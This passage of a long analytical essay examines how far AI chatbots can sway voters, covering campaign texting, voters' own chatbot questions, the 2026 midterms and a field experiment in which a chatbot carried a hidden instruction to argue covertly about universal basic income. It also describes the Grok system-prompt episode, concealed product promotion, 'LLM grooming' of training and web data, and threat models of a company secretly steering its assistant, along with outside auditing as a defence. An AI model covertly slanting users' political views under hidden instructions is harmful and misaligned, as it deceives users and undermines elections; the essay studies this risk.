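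The estimate is generous for several reasons. Both percentages measure the gap between the effects of two opposing chatbots, which is about twice the effect of one chatbot alone. Many of the 10,000 probably sent only a message or two, while Lin and colleagues paid their participants to complete three rounds. Some people who replied may not have voted, and others already supported Taylor. However, an undecided voter who answers a text without being paid may be unusually open to an argument, especially about a judge they know little about.

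At Wisconsin's reply rate and the higher effect, texting 10,000 people would win about nine votes and change the margin by at most 18. A campaign that texted every voter in its state could therefore change the result only in a race decided by about 0.2 percentage points or less.

The calculation leaves out the 99% who never replied, some of whom presumably read the text. Ordinary campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. The same effect among 1.1 million people would add 2,750 voters. If 60% of them chose Taylor, the margin would grow by 550 votes even without AI, nearly as much as the lower chatbot estimate. But a text about a judge in a spring election might affect turnout differently.

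As of early December 2026, no campaign, vendor or research group appears to have published a randomised test of AI texting's effect on votes or turnout. The reported numbers show only how many people answered, so any estimate of the effect on votes has to come from studies of other people in other settings.

The campaign could easily test the chatbot's effect on turnout. It could let the chatbot answer a random half of the people who reply and send the other half a link to the candidate's website, then compare the two groups' turnout in public records. With 5,000 people in each group, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 2.8-point difference. Measuring vote choice would require a survey afterwards, which people who already dislike political texts might not answer.

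### Voters who ask for themselves

Voters who ask a chatbot about the ballot are already paying attention, which is the hardest thing for a campaign to get. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that 8 per cent of 5,273 adults surveyed between 12 and 18 October were using chatbots for information about the elections. That share of US adults is roughly 20 million people, about two thousand times the number who replied in Wisconsin.

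Most adults who used AI chatbots for election information wanted facts. In *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of them had asked about candidates' positions and 71% had checked something they had heard elsewhere. But 40%, or about 3% of all U.S. adults, had sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. The 40% has a margin of error of almost six points because it is based on 427 people. About 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults.

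The numbers are much smaller in AI companies' conversation logs. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 250,000 Claude conversations from one week. In the United States, about 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%.

Jonathan Nagler, a political scientist at New York University, found higher figures in two other datasets, one from xAI's Grok and one of conversations donated by ChatGPT users. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that between 5% and 18% of queries were political, and that far more of these asked for facts than for a judgment such as which candidate to support. Neither set represents chatbot users in general. Grok is built into the social network X, where politics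 is a constant topic, and people who donate their chats may differ from those who don't.

Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that nearly half of political requests ended in an explanation, more than 20% in an analysis or summary, and only 3% in advice or a recommendation.

### Why the surveys and the logs differ

Pew counted people, while Anthropic counted conversations. Suppose 100 chatbot users each start 30 conversations in a month, and 15 of them ask about the election once. Then 15% of users have asked about the election, but only 0.5% of the 3,000 conversations are about it. Both percentages match the actual figures, with 15% of chatbot users in Pew's survey using them for election information. The 30 conversations are invented, but people who use an assistant for work, recipes and homework could easily reach that number.

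The gap is wider for voting advice. Forty per cent of the election users Pew surveyed had sought suggestions on how to choose, while only about 2% of Claude's election conversations asked for a voting recommendation (0.01% of all conversations divided by 0.51%). Pew's question was broader, and a voter might ask ten questions about candidates' positions for every request for a recommendation. Anthropic's 0.01% is also only about 25 conversations in the sample.

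Estimates of political chatbot use also depend on when they are made. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American Claude conversations touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The election share was about ten times what the company had found in October, so a log from an ordinary week misses the period when many people decide. Pre-election surveys that ask about plans can overstate use. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots, nearly twice the 8% of adults who reported doing so in October.

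Neither method covers everyone who sees an AI's description of a candidate. Caucus AI expected a much larger share of the electorate to see AI-written summaries in Google Search, and people who read one may not think of it as asking a chatbot.

### What the assistants told them

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old in West Virginia who spent hours going through the ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot said it shouldn't tell Johnson how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates by criteria Johnson chose. Johnson usually votes for Republicans outside Trump's movement but holds left-wing views on immigration. The chatbot described what the Republican senator had supported on that issue.

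The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a voter who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from finishing in the top two in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt did not.

Claude was helping with a goal the voter already had, which is different from changing the voter's mind. An assistant could still influence the outcome by selecting which facts to mention. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might pick out whatever supports the way someone already leans, making them more confident without teaching them much. That would strengthen the opinions voters already hold, and it would not show up as a gain for either party.

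Chatbots' ordinary mistakes could also affect votes. Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. According to Bode and Groome, most chatbots were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, and accuracy was lower in Spanish. A voter given the wrong polling date could miss the election without being persuaded of anything. Chatbots can also be wrong about candidates. A Utah consultant told Deseret News that in 2024 ChatGPT had recommended a candidate to him, falsely citing an endorsement from Trump.

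The best experimental evidence on chatbots as voting advisers comes from the University of Toronto. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which Semra Sevi and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35 to talk to a chatbot about the policies that mattered to them. The researchers found large effects on knowledge. But they recruited their participants, whereas the voters in Pew's survey had chosen to ask a chatbot.

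### Did the midterms show no sign of AI persuasion?

Two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli argued that AI persuasion has left no visible trace, citing three observations about the election. Republicans did most of the spending on AI-generated advertisements and lost badly. They also did worse than in the polls, though effective AI messages should have produced a late swing towards them. And few voters replied to texts from AI chatbots.

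Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). In Texas, Republicans made an AI video that showed James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, reading out his own old social media posts, but he won the race.

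AI makes a video advertisement cheaper to produce, but the campaign still pays to show it to people who can't ask it questions. Coppock and colleagues' 2016 experiments suggest that an ordinary advertisement moves vote choice by less than a point, so a small effect from an AI-generated one is unsurprising and is weak evidence about conversations. A fair test would compare each AI-generated advertisement with the human-made one that would otherwise have run.

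*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) cites Republican strategists who say that campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. These strategists had just lost, so they have reasons to blame the tools or to defend them. Some evidence suggests that openly artificial ads put people off. In a study by the foundation of the political consultants' trade association, reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, adding an AI disclaimer to a video made voters significantly more distrustful of it. But *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer, so viewers of most of them would have to spot the AI themselves to feel that distrust.

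The polling argument is more interesting because it uses votes, the outcome that matters. Tadepalli notes that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But the error would also have been four points if AI advertisements had won Republicans one point and the polls would otherwise have underestimated Democrats by five. The polling error combines everything the polls got wrong, so the advertisements' share can't be separated without a comparison group.

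The polls could have missed for many other reasons. Five days before the vote, Dimock (2026) warned in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* about fake respondents, synthetic AI surveys and unknowns about the election itself. AI may therefore have distorted the polls without persuading voters.

Measuring the late swing would also miss earlier persuasion. In October, Rogelberg put spending on AI advertisements at $137 million, almost three-quarters of the final total. The polls would already have counted any voters those advertisements had won over by then.

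The small size of the effects is the larger difficulty. The most generous estimate for the Wisconsin texts, a 2,000-vote change in the margin, would be less than 0.1% of the 2025 electorate. That is about a fiftieth of the polling error that Tadepalli describes, and no analysis of election results could detect it.

The midterm results are good evidence against an overwhelming effect from AI advertisements, but almost no evidence about an effect of a point or less. If AI messages had moved ten voters in every hundred towards the party that spent 90% of the money, Republicans would probably have done better than their polls, or at least not so much worse.

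Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. This evidence covers only reach, and only the operations that OpenAI caught. It also concerns social media posts, which people can scroll past, as they can with advertisements.

The low response to AI texts is the strongest of the three observations because it comes from real campaigns, and the figures from Wisconsin and from Vector Political's 2.5 million texts are similar. It supports Tadepalli's explanation, that study participants volunteer their attention while voters don't, more than the idea that AI is unpersuasive once someone is listening. Few campaigns had tried AI texts, however. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had signed up roughly half of the 100 or more it was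 aiming for by the summer of 2026.

None of these observations covers voters who start the conversation themselves. Anthropic found that requests for help comparing options or choosing one were far more common for judgeships, ballot measures and other contests that get little attention. Pollsters rarely survey these contests, and campaign spending records don't include voters' private questions to assistants, so neither polling errors nor advertising budgets would reveal whether assistants leaned towards one side. To find out, researchers would need to give similar voters different assistants and compare how they voted.

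## An eight-week field experiment with a chatbot in daily use

In the summer and autumn of 2026, Velez and colleagues tested how much a slanted chatbot changes voters' opinions of a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. They built a chatbot, recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks, and told it to argue with some of them about UBI whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. Everyone came from the same sample and answered the same questions, so the researchers could directly compare the effect of a typical survey experiment with the effect in ordinary use.

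### The Grok episode

Velez and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a company quietly told its assistant to push a political view. Something similar had already happened, though clumsily, on 14 May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa on X. The South African government says there is no evidence for that claim. According to Newsday (2025), many of the users had asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball, video games or a streaming service's change of name. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers.

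xAI said that an employee had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Kachwala (2025), in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, reports that the change had bypassed the company's normal review. xAI promised to monitor Grok round the clock and to publish its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation.

Users noticed because Grok raised the subject everywhere. Golbeck thought someone had hard-coded the answer and mistakenly made it come up much more often than intended. A more careful instruction might have gone unnoticed, and Velez and colleagues, who cite the episode, tested one of that kind.

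### How the experiment worked

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, signed up. The chatbot could search the web, hold spoken conversations and import a user's preferences from another assistant. By default it ran on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, but participants could switch to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

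For about four weeks participants simply got used to the chatbot. They earned $2 for each weekly survey, which asked about several policies including UBI, and more for completing set tasks. Then the researchers randomly assigned the 3,160 who were still active to three groups:

- **Stealth persuasion (1,422 people).** For eight weeks from 5 August, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's own view of UBI.
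- **One overt conversation (632 people).** These participants used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, a chatbot openly argued against their view.
- **Control (1,106 people).** These participants used the ordinary chatbot and had a placebo conversation in the final survey.

The hidden instruction told the chatbot to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation. If no opening arose, it had to "let the conversation pass without mentioning it at all".

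Velez and colleagues chose UBI partly to give the chatbot as many chances as possible to raise the topic. Only 0.04% of conversations on the platform concerned abortion and 0.3% immigration, while 1.8% concerned economic problems and 4.5% everyday questions of money and work. In September the researchers gave all three groups a daily news digest and suggested conversation topics, both selected to lead towards UBI.

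Even so, the chatbot raised UBI more often when it favoured the policy than when it opposed it. With a first draft of the instruction, it mentioned UBI in 8 of 40 test conversations when arguing for it and in 2 of 40 when arguing against it. The final wording narrowed the gap in tests, but in the first week of real use, 29% of participants whose chatbot favoured UBI had encountered the subject, compared with 16% of those whose chatbot opposed it. Presumably a payment to everyone is easier to bring up as a solution to someone's problem than as something to be wary of.

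### A tenth of the effect

In the final survey, participants answered three questions about UBI before and after the embedded chat. The table uses the answers from before the chat to compare stealth persuasion with no persuasion, and the answers from after it to compare the overt conversation with the placebo. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
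|---|---|---|
| Opinion of UBI, in SDs | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly UBI, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

The stealth effect is only just distinguishable from zero. It passes the one-sided test that the researchers registered in advance, which is a fair choice because they had predicted the direction, but the two-sided interval touches zero. The top of that interval is a fifth of the overt effect, so the overt effect was clearly larger. Uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the gap, because 81% of each group answered the final survey.

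Velez and colleagues converted answers into hypothetical votes in the same way for both groups, so the conversion does not favour either method.

### From 64 conversations to one argument

Participants held 202,521 conversations during the eight weeks, or about 64 each. In about 18 of those 64, the participant wrote something that could have led to UBI, according to a program the researchers used to sort the messages. The stealth chatbot brought up UBI in about one in nine of those conversations. Overall, it raised UBI in 3.4% of its conversations, or about two per participant, and clearly argued the assigned side in an average of 1.2 per participant.

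About 60% of the stealth group encountered UBI at least once, but some of them only saw it mentioned, without any argument against their view. Only 44% had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side.

Among people who answered the final survey, who tended to use the chatbot more, the hidden instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points. Dividing the intent-to-treat effect by this difference gives the complier average causal effect:

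0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.068 SD

(Velez and colleagues calculated the 0.068 from unrounded figures. It is slightly higher than the earlier estimate of 0.06, which counted everyone who encountered UBI at all.)

The overt effect was about 10.5 times the stealth effect. Adjusting for exposure doubles the stealth effect and reduces the ratio to about five, so low exposure explains only some of the gap. The people in the stealth group whom the chatbot argued with had an average of nearly three such conversations each, which together moved them about a fifth as far as one overt conversation moved the other group.

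### What could explain the remaining factor of five

The arguments in ordinary use were short. The sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Someone who asks for help with a budget and gets two sentences about a national cash payment has little reason to think about them, and the chatbot doesn't answer any objections they have. Long, fact-heavy conversations were also the most persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' survey experiments.

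Opinions may also have drifted back before the final survey. Velez and colleagues looked at the 24% of respondents who had written a message with an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours. For this group, the intent-to-treat effect was 0.099 SD (roughly 0.03 to 0.17) and the complier effect was 0.14, two-fifths of the overt effect. When they widened the window to seven days, the complier effect fell to 0.087. The drop looks like fading, but the researchers caution against a causal reading because participants were not randomly assigned to have a recent opening. Heavier users are more likely to have had one, and the stealth effect was larger among the heaviest users.

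A side experiment measured fading more cleanly. In July, before the UBI instruction existed, the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to present both sides, and paid participants to discuss social media with it. The one-sided chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 SD. The effect fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later, and to 0.03 SD, no longer distinguishable from zero, by the final survey, nine weeks after the instruction had ended.

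Demand effects probably inflated the overt group's answers more than the stealth group's, because participants in the overt group answered minutes after a chatbot had argued with them, while the stealth group answered an ordinary survey.

The table gives a rough idea of how these explanations could combine to make up the factor of 10.5.

| Explanation | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 2.0 | The 51-point difference |
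| Fading | 1.7 | 60% of the social media effect remained after three weeks |
| Demand effects | 1.5 | A third of the overt effect was politeness |
| Brief mentions and everything else | 2.1 | What is left over |

Only the first factor comes from the UBI experiment. Three weeks is a guess at the age of a typical stealth argument, and it may be too long, since many participants first encountered UBI after the news digest arrived in September. One third is near the top of the plausible range for demand effects. If fading and demand effects were both negligible, the brevity of the stealth arguments would have to explain the whole factor of five. That is also plausible, because the overt chats contained four times as many words about UBI.

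### More openings did not mean more persuasion

If people changed their minds little because they had too few conversations about UBI, those who had more should have changed their minds more. But participants partly chose how many persuasive conversations they had, so comparing them by that number would be misleading. Velez and colleagues instead replayed each participant's conversations from before the treatment under the hidden instruction and counted how often the chatbot would have raised UBI.

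The prediction worked, as the third of the stealth group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 in the third with the fewest. But participants with higher predicted exposure were no more persuaded, with a stealth effect 0.003 SD lower (−0.045 to 0.038) for each standard deviation of predicted exposure.

Velez and colleagues treat this as a sign that the message did little even for those who received it, but the test is too imprecise to rule out a steady gain from each extra conversation. If every persuasive conversation had the average effect, about 0.03 SD, the extra conversation in the top third would have added another 0.03 SD. The top and bottom thirds are about two standard deviations apart in predicted exposure, so the experiment could only show that the difference in effect between them was between about −0.09 and 0.08 SD, a range that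 includes 0.03.

The result does rule out that each extra mention had an effect close to that of an overt conversation, which would have produced a gap of nearly 0.4. People with many openings may also have been harder to persuade, because they talk to a chatbot about money and work more often than others do, and some of them had probably thought about the subject before.

### Whether the chatbot was a weak persuader

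A small effect could also mean that the researchers had built a poor persuader. They tested this before the launch with 1,000 people on Prolific, each of whom had one conversation about UBI or an unrelated subject. DeepSeek moved opinions by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD. Most of the stealth arguments probably came from DeepSeek, since only 28% of participants ever switched to Claude, but 0.56 SD is still a large effect.

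It is also larger than the 0.36 SD that the overt conversation produced among the registered voters. The two studies weren't designed to be compared, and the voters had answered a question on UBI every week, which may have made their views harder to change. But a reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper suspected that people who sign up for online studies are easier to persuade than others, and the difference fits that suspicion. If so, part of the gap between survey experiments and elections comes from who takes part in the surveys.

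The social media experiment showed that a concealed instruction can work when people have been asked to discuss the subject. The effect was 0.17 SD, two and a half times the complier effect for UBI. That chatbot was also less restrained. It could argue throughout the conversation, draw on the strongest evidence for its side and steer the user's web searches.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that PsyPost covered, in which a much older model, GPT-3.5, changed people's opinions on obscure subjects after being given hidden partisan instructions. In a second task, the 299 participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among four services, and 48% asked the model for its opinion. Democrats who had consulted the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 points on average (2.4 to 9.0). Participants who noticed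 the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't.

The strongest evidence that hidden persuasion can have a large effect comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of Kindle titles. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored one. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. When the chatbot was also told to conceal the promotion, the figure fell to 40.7%, still nearly twice the rate for the search page. Only about 15% of people in that group reported any bias.

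People shopping for a book want a recommendation, so every conversation gives the chatbot a chance to persuade them. They usually have no settled opinion of the titles on offer, and they choose on the spot. Little was at stake in the book experiment, since most participants preferred a $1 bonus to the book they had picked. Participants in the UBI experiment were using the chatbot for other things, already had a view on UBI, and answered the survey days or weeks later.

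A voter who asks an assistant to compare two candidates for a judgeship is more like the shopper. Such conversations were rare on Velez and colleagues' platform. About 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms, or one for every two participants over eight weeks, compared with about 18 openings per participant to promote UBI. But the experiment ended five weeks before the election, and according to Anthropic's figures, election questions become far more common on polling day. A chatbot with a hidden preference would get fewer chances to promote a candidate than to promote UBI, but each chance could have a larger effect.

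### What the users noticed

Participants in the stealth group agreed slightly more than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it (0.11 SD each). These shifts are about an eighth of a step on a five-point scale. The differences were much larger for the overt chat, at 1.55 SD for trying to persuade and 1.28 SD for bias.

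Velez and colleagues conclude that manipulation has a commercial cost, because users who notice it may leave. Their evidence is thin. Trust in the platform did not fall, and the stealth group sent about as many messages as the others (four fewer per person, with an interval from 14 fewer to 7 more). But the researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week, which would keep an annoyed user from leaving, so neither the survey answers nor the message counts show what a paying customer would do.

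A company that made its chatbot argue harder might make it less pleasant to use. The researchers took 437 messages that the stealth chatbot had answered by mentioning UBI and generated a new reply to each under the openly persuasive instruction. They then scored both replies with a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The stealth reply scored higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of the pairs where the overt reply also raised UBI. The scores are predictions, and nobody asked the users themselves, but the result supports this idea.

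### How far the result carries

The overt effect of 0.36 SD is a best case for that kind of persuasion, because participants answered straight after the chat. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small. That survey would also have measured how much of the overt effect lasted.

In studies by Hackenburg's and Chen's groups, chatbots kept between 36% and 57% of their persuasive effect after four or five weeks. As a rough guess, if the overt effect faded at similar rates, 0.13 to 0.20 SD would remain. A company could leave a hidden instruction running until election day, while a campaign's single conversation might be a month old by then. The overt conversation would then have four to six times the effect of stealth persuasion, instead of ten times.

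No one in the experiment voted on UBI. Velez and colleagues picked the issue because opinions on it should be easy to change. Few Americans think about it often, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. The researchers expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. They are probably right about a presidential race, where even overt chatbots moved people very little. It is less clear that effects would be smaller in an obscure contest, where voters start with weaker opinions than most people have about UBI.

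The hidden instruction was also mild. Velez and colleagues point out that a determined company could train a model to persuade, which they did not try, and that chatbots drawing on biased sources might have larger effects. A company could also have its assistant raise a subject more often or argue at greater length, though this would make the effort easier to spot. Each of these changes might close part of the remaining gap.

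Payment and forewarning probably biased the result in opposite directions. Paying people for ten conversations a week and sending them a digest designed to lead to the topic of UBI created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. But participants knew they were in a study, and the consent form had warned them they might see persuasive information.

Showing people a chatbot's instructions can make it much less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It moved opinions by 12.6 points when participants saw no label and by 13.1 points when a prominent label identified it as an AI, which nearly all of them had realised anyway. The shift fell to 6.3 points when the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would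 argue for and the order to hide its aim. Participants in that group argued back more but did not leave the conversation sooner.

That notice appeared immediately before the chat and named the chatbot's goal. Velez and colleagues' participants had read a general statement in a consent form weeks earlier, which should have had a much weaker effect. Even if the form had halved the stealth effect, the corrected effect would be 0.068 SD, still a fifth of the overt effect. The overt group had read the same form, so any lasting wariness would have weakened both effects.

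Four weeks may also be too short for people to come to rely on an assistant. The stealth effect was 0.060 SD among participants who trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 among those who didn't. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear from this experiment whether years of use would make people more receptive.

The participants also differed from registered voters overall. Among those randomised, 52% were registered Democrats and 16% Republicans, compared with 39% and 31% in the three states' voter files. About 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters. People this engaged are often harder to persuade, although those who volunteer to try a new chatbot may be easier to persuade.

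The experiment's last limit is its size. The interval for the hypothetical vote runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one, so the instruction could have been useless or strong enough to decide a close ballot measure. Narrowing the margin of error to one point either way would take about seven times as many participants, or more than 20,000 people using the same chatbot for eight weeks. Few university researchers could afford that, but a company with a popular assistant could run the experiment on its own users.

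## What the explanations imply for threats to elections

Persuasion has to pass through several steps before it changes a vote, and the cases lost most of their effect at different ones.

| Case | Where most of the effect disappeared | What nobody measured |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign contact, 49 field experiments | Acceptance close to a general election, fading before that | The combined effect of a whole campaign |
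| Candidate chatbots, three countries | Acceptance, in the American race | Votes cast |
| Policy and petition chatbots, Britain | Fading, over months | Votes cast |
| Advertisements in the 2016 race | Acceptance | Votes cast |
| Chatbot advertised on Meta | Exposure (0.4% of accounts typed anything) | How far those people's views moved |
| AI campaign texts, 2026 | Exposure (about 1% replied) | Opinions, turnout and votes |
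| Voters' own questions, 2026 | Unknown | Whether the answers changed a vote |
| Slanted assistant, eight weeks | Exposure, then acceptance of brief mentions | Votes cast |

In studies that paid people to listen, the losses came late in the process, but campaigns and advertisements that had to find their own audience lost almost everyone at the start.

How much these explanations matter depends on the threat model, meaning who could cause harm, how, and which steps must succeed. For example, a campaign has to find an audience for its chatbot, while the maker of a popular assistant already has one.

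### Chatbots that contact voters

When a campaign or foreign state texts voters, it loses nearly all of them before its chatbot has made an argument. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that getting people to listen is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon expects these obstacles to limit persuasive AI for the foreseeable future, whether it is used to help people stop smoking or to swing an election. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) makes a similar argument about the 2024 elections, in which generative AI did not have the large effects many people had predicted and traditional sources of influence mattered more.

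An article from King's College London disagrees and calls chatbots perfect tools for political persuasion, because they work cheaply, in any language and at any hour. Low cost answers part of Simon's argument. A sender who pays almost nothing per text can accept a 1% reply rate, and 100 million texts at Wisconsin's reply rate would bring about 900,000 replies. But those replies would come from all over the country, and a campaign can't text more voters than a state has. At Wisconsin's rate, texting every voter in a state would change the result only if the margin was about 0.2 points or less.

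Of the explanations, inattention reduces the threat to elections the most. Demand effects hardly matter, because cutting a chatbot's persuasiveness by a third makes little difference when 99% of people never hear it. The difference between opinions and actions could make the threat more serious. In the British petition experiments, signing rose mainly among people who already supported the cause, so a campaign might gain more by using a chatbot to get its own supporters to vote than by using it to argue with opponents.

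A foreign state is also at a disadvantage because it must hide its role. In experiments, warning people that a chatbot might be slanted cut its effect by a quarter to a half, and news of a foreign operation would be a similar warning. Company rules are less of an obstacle. OpenAI restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, but a small open model can be made about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o.

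### A company that steers its own assistant

The maker of a popular assistant already has an audience, but elections seldom come up in users' conversations with it, and a passing mention has little persuasive effect.

Take a state where five million people vote and Baker beats Adams by 12,000 votes, close to Joe Biden's margin in Georgia in 2020. Suppose 30% of the voters use one assistant. Pew's figures imply that a little over half of American adults use chatbots, so this assistant would have more than half the market. Its owner prefers Adams and gives it a hidden instruction that wins over between zero and one user in every hundred. At the top of that range:

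- Users: 5,000,000 × 0.30 = 1,500,000
- Voters who switch: 1,500,000 × 0.01 = 15,000
- Change in the margin: 15,000 × 2 = 30,000

Adams would win by 18,000 votes. Any effect above 0.4 points would be enough to change the result from a Baker win to an Adams win.

The one-point estimate comes from the hypothetical vote on UBI in Velez and colleagues' experiment. It could easily be wrong, because its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. An effect of 3.7 points would move the vote margin in this example by 111,000 votes towards Adams, and an effect of −1.6 points would move it by 48,000 towards Baker.

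The same experiment also supports a higher estimate. The overt conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations and the hypothetical vote by 21 points. If votes shift in proportion to opinions, the stealth effect of 0.034 standard deviations should move the vote by about two points.

Other considerations lower the figure. The chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each participant already thought, but about half of the users of a company backing Adams would already agree with it. If only the other half could switch, one point would become half a point, which is still just enough in this example.

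The choice of subject probably matters more. In the American presidential race, an overt conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris's share by only 2.1 points. If stealth persuasion again had a tenth of the overt effect, it would win 0.2 points among users and change the margin by 6,000 votes, half of what Adams needs.

An assistant could favour the same party in every state, whereas an ordinary campaign's advantage in one state doesn't carry over to the next. Suppose the margins in the 435 races for the US House of Representatives are spread evenly between 0 and 40 points. A shift of 0.6 points in the margin, the figure from the one-point example, would exceed the gap in six or seven races. The favoured party would have won roughly half of those anyway, so it would gain about three seats. Republicans won the House in 2024 by 220 seats to 215, so a loss of three seats would have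 given Democrats control. With an effect of 0.2 points, the expected gain falls to less than one seat.

Velez and colleagues think survey experiments overstate the danger to elections, but they write that effects as small as theirs could still matter in a close race.

Their main suggested defence is to audit chatbots from outside. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so researchers can give it the same prompts every week and look for changes. The stealth chatbot mentioned UBI in 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who held 300 similar conversations would see about ten mentions, which would stand out if an unaltered assistant rarely raised the subject. But the auditor would have to be looking for UBI, and a company could choose any subject. Velez and colleagues point out that a general lean to the left or right would be easier to catch, because it would change answers on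 many subjects at once.

Competing messages offer little protection here, since Baker's staff never see the conversations, and demand effects probably did little to inflate the stealth estimate.

### Voters who ask for advice

Voters who ask a chatbot about the ballot choose to see its answers and pay attention to them. The main limit on its influence is that few voters ask. In October 2026, 8% of American adults were using chatbots for election information, and about 3% had sought suggestions on how to choose a candidate.

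If those 8% all asked about the same ballot measure, and slanted answers won over 10 of every 100 of them, the measure would gain 0.8 points of the vote and 1.6 points in the margin. That rate of persuasion is about half the effect of Velez and colleagues' overt conversation. If only the 3% who want help choosing asked, the gain in the margin would be 0.6 points, the same as from the steered assistant above, which had ten times as many users. Both figures are guesses, because no experiment has followed people from asking their own question to casting their ballot.

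Two of the explanations for weak effects in elections don't apply well to voters who ask a chatbot for advice. Persuasion has little time to fade when someone fills in a postal ballot with the chatbot still open. People who ask for advice also want to hear the argument, so they are less likely to ignore it. Prior knowledge still makes them harder to persuade, at least in prominent races.

Ordinary mistakes are less dangerous than a slant because random errors about candidates tend to hurt both sides. But errors aren't always random. According to Bode and Groome, chatbots' answers about how and when to vote were less accurate in Spanish, and the language of the question also affected whether Google showed an AI overview. If Spanish-speaking voters lean towards one party, that party loses more from the mistakes, though nobody intended it.

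An outsider could also slant a chatbot's answers without access to the model, by planting material that the model will pick up. EU officials call this "LLM grooming" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot). One of them, Chiara Zannini, has urged AI companies to cooperate in detecting it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Cooperate to detect 'LLM grooming,' EU official tells AI companies*). The same article describes a report that Russia and China are polluting training data. Velez and colleagues mention a domestic version, in which political campaigns shape web pages so that chatbots will repeat them.

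Web search gives people one easier way to influence voters through a chatbot, because they can plant a page for it to find. Before the midterms, Anthropic ran more than 600 prompts to check that election questions made Claude search the web, because a model's training data is out of date by polling day. But a search can only return what people have published. A planted page about a Senate race would compete with thousands of articles, while a single convincing website might supply most of what a chatbot finds about a school board candidate. The page would still have to appear in the search results, and the chatbot would have to rely on it. There are no public figures on how often either happens.

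### Networks of fake accounts

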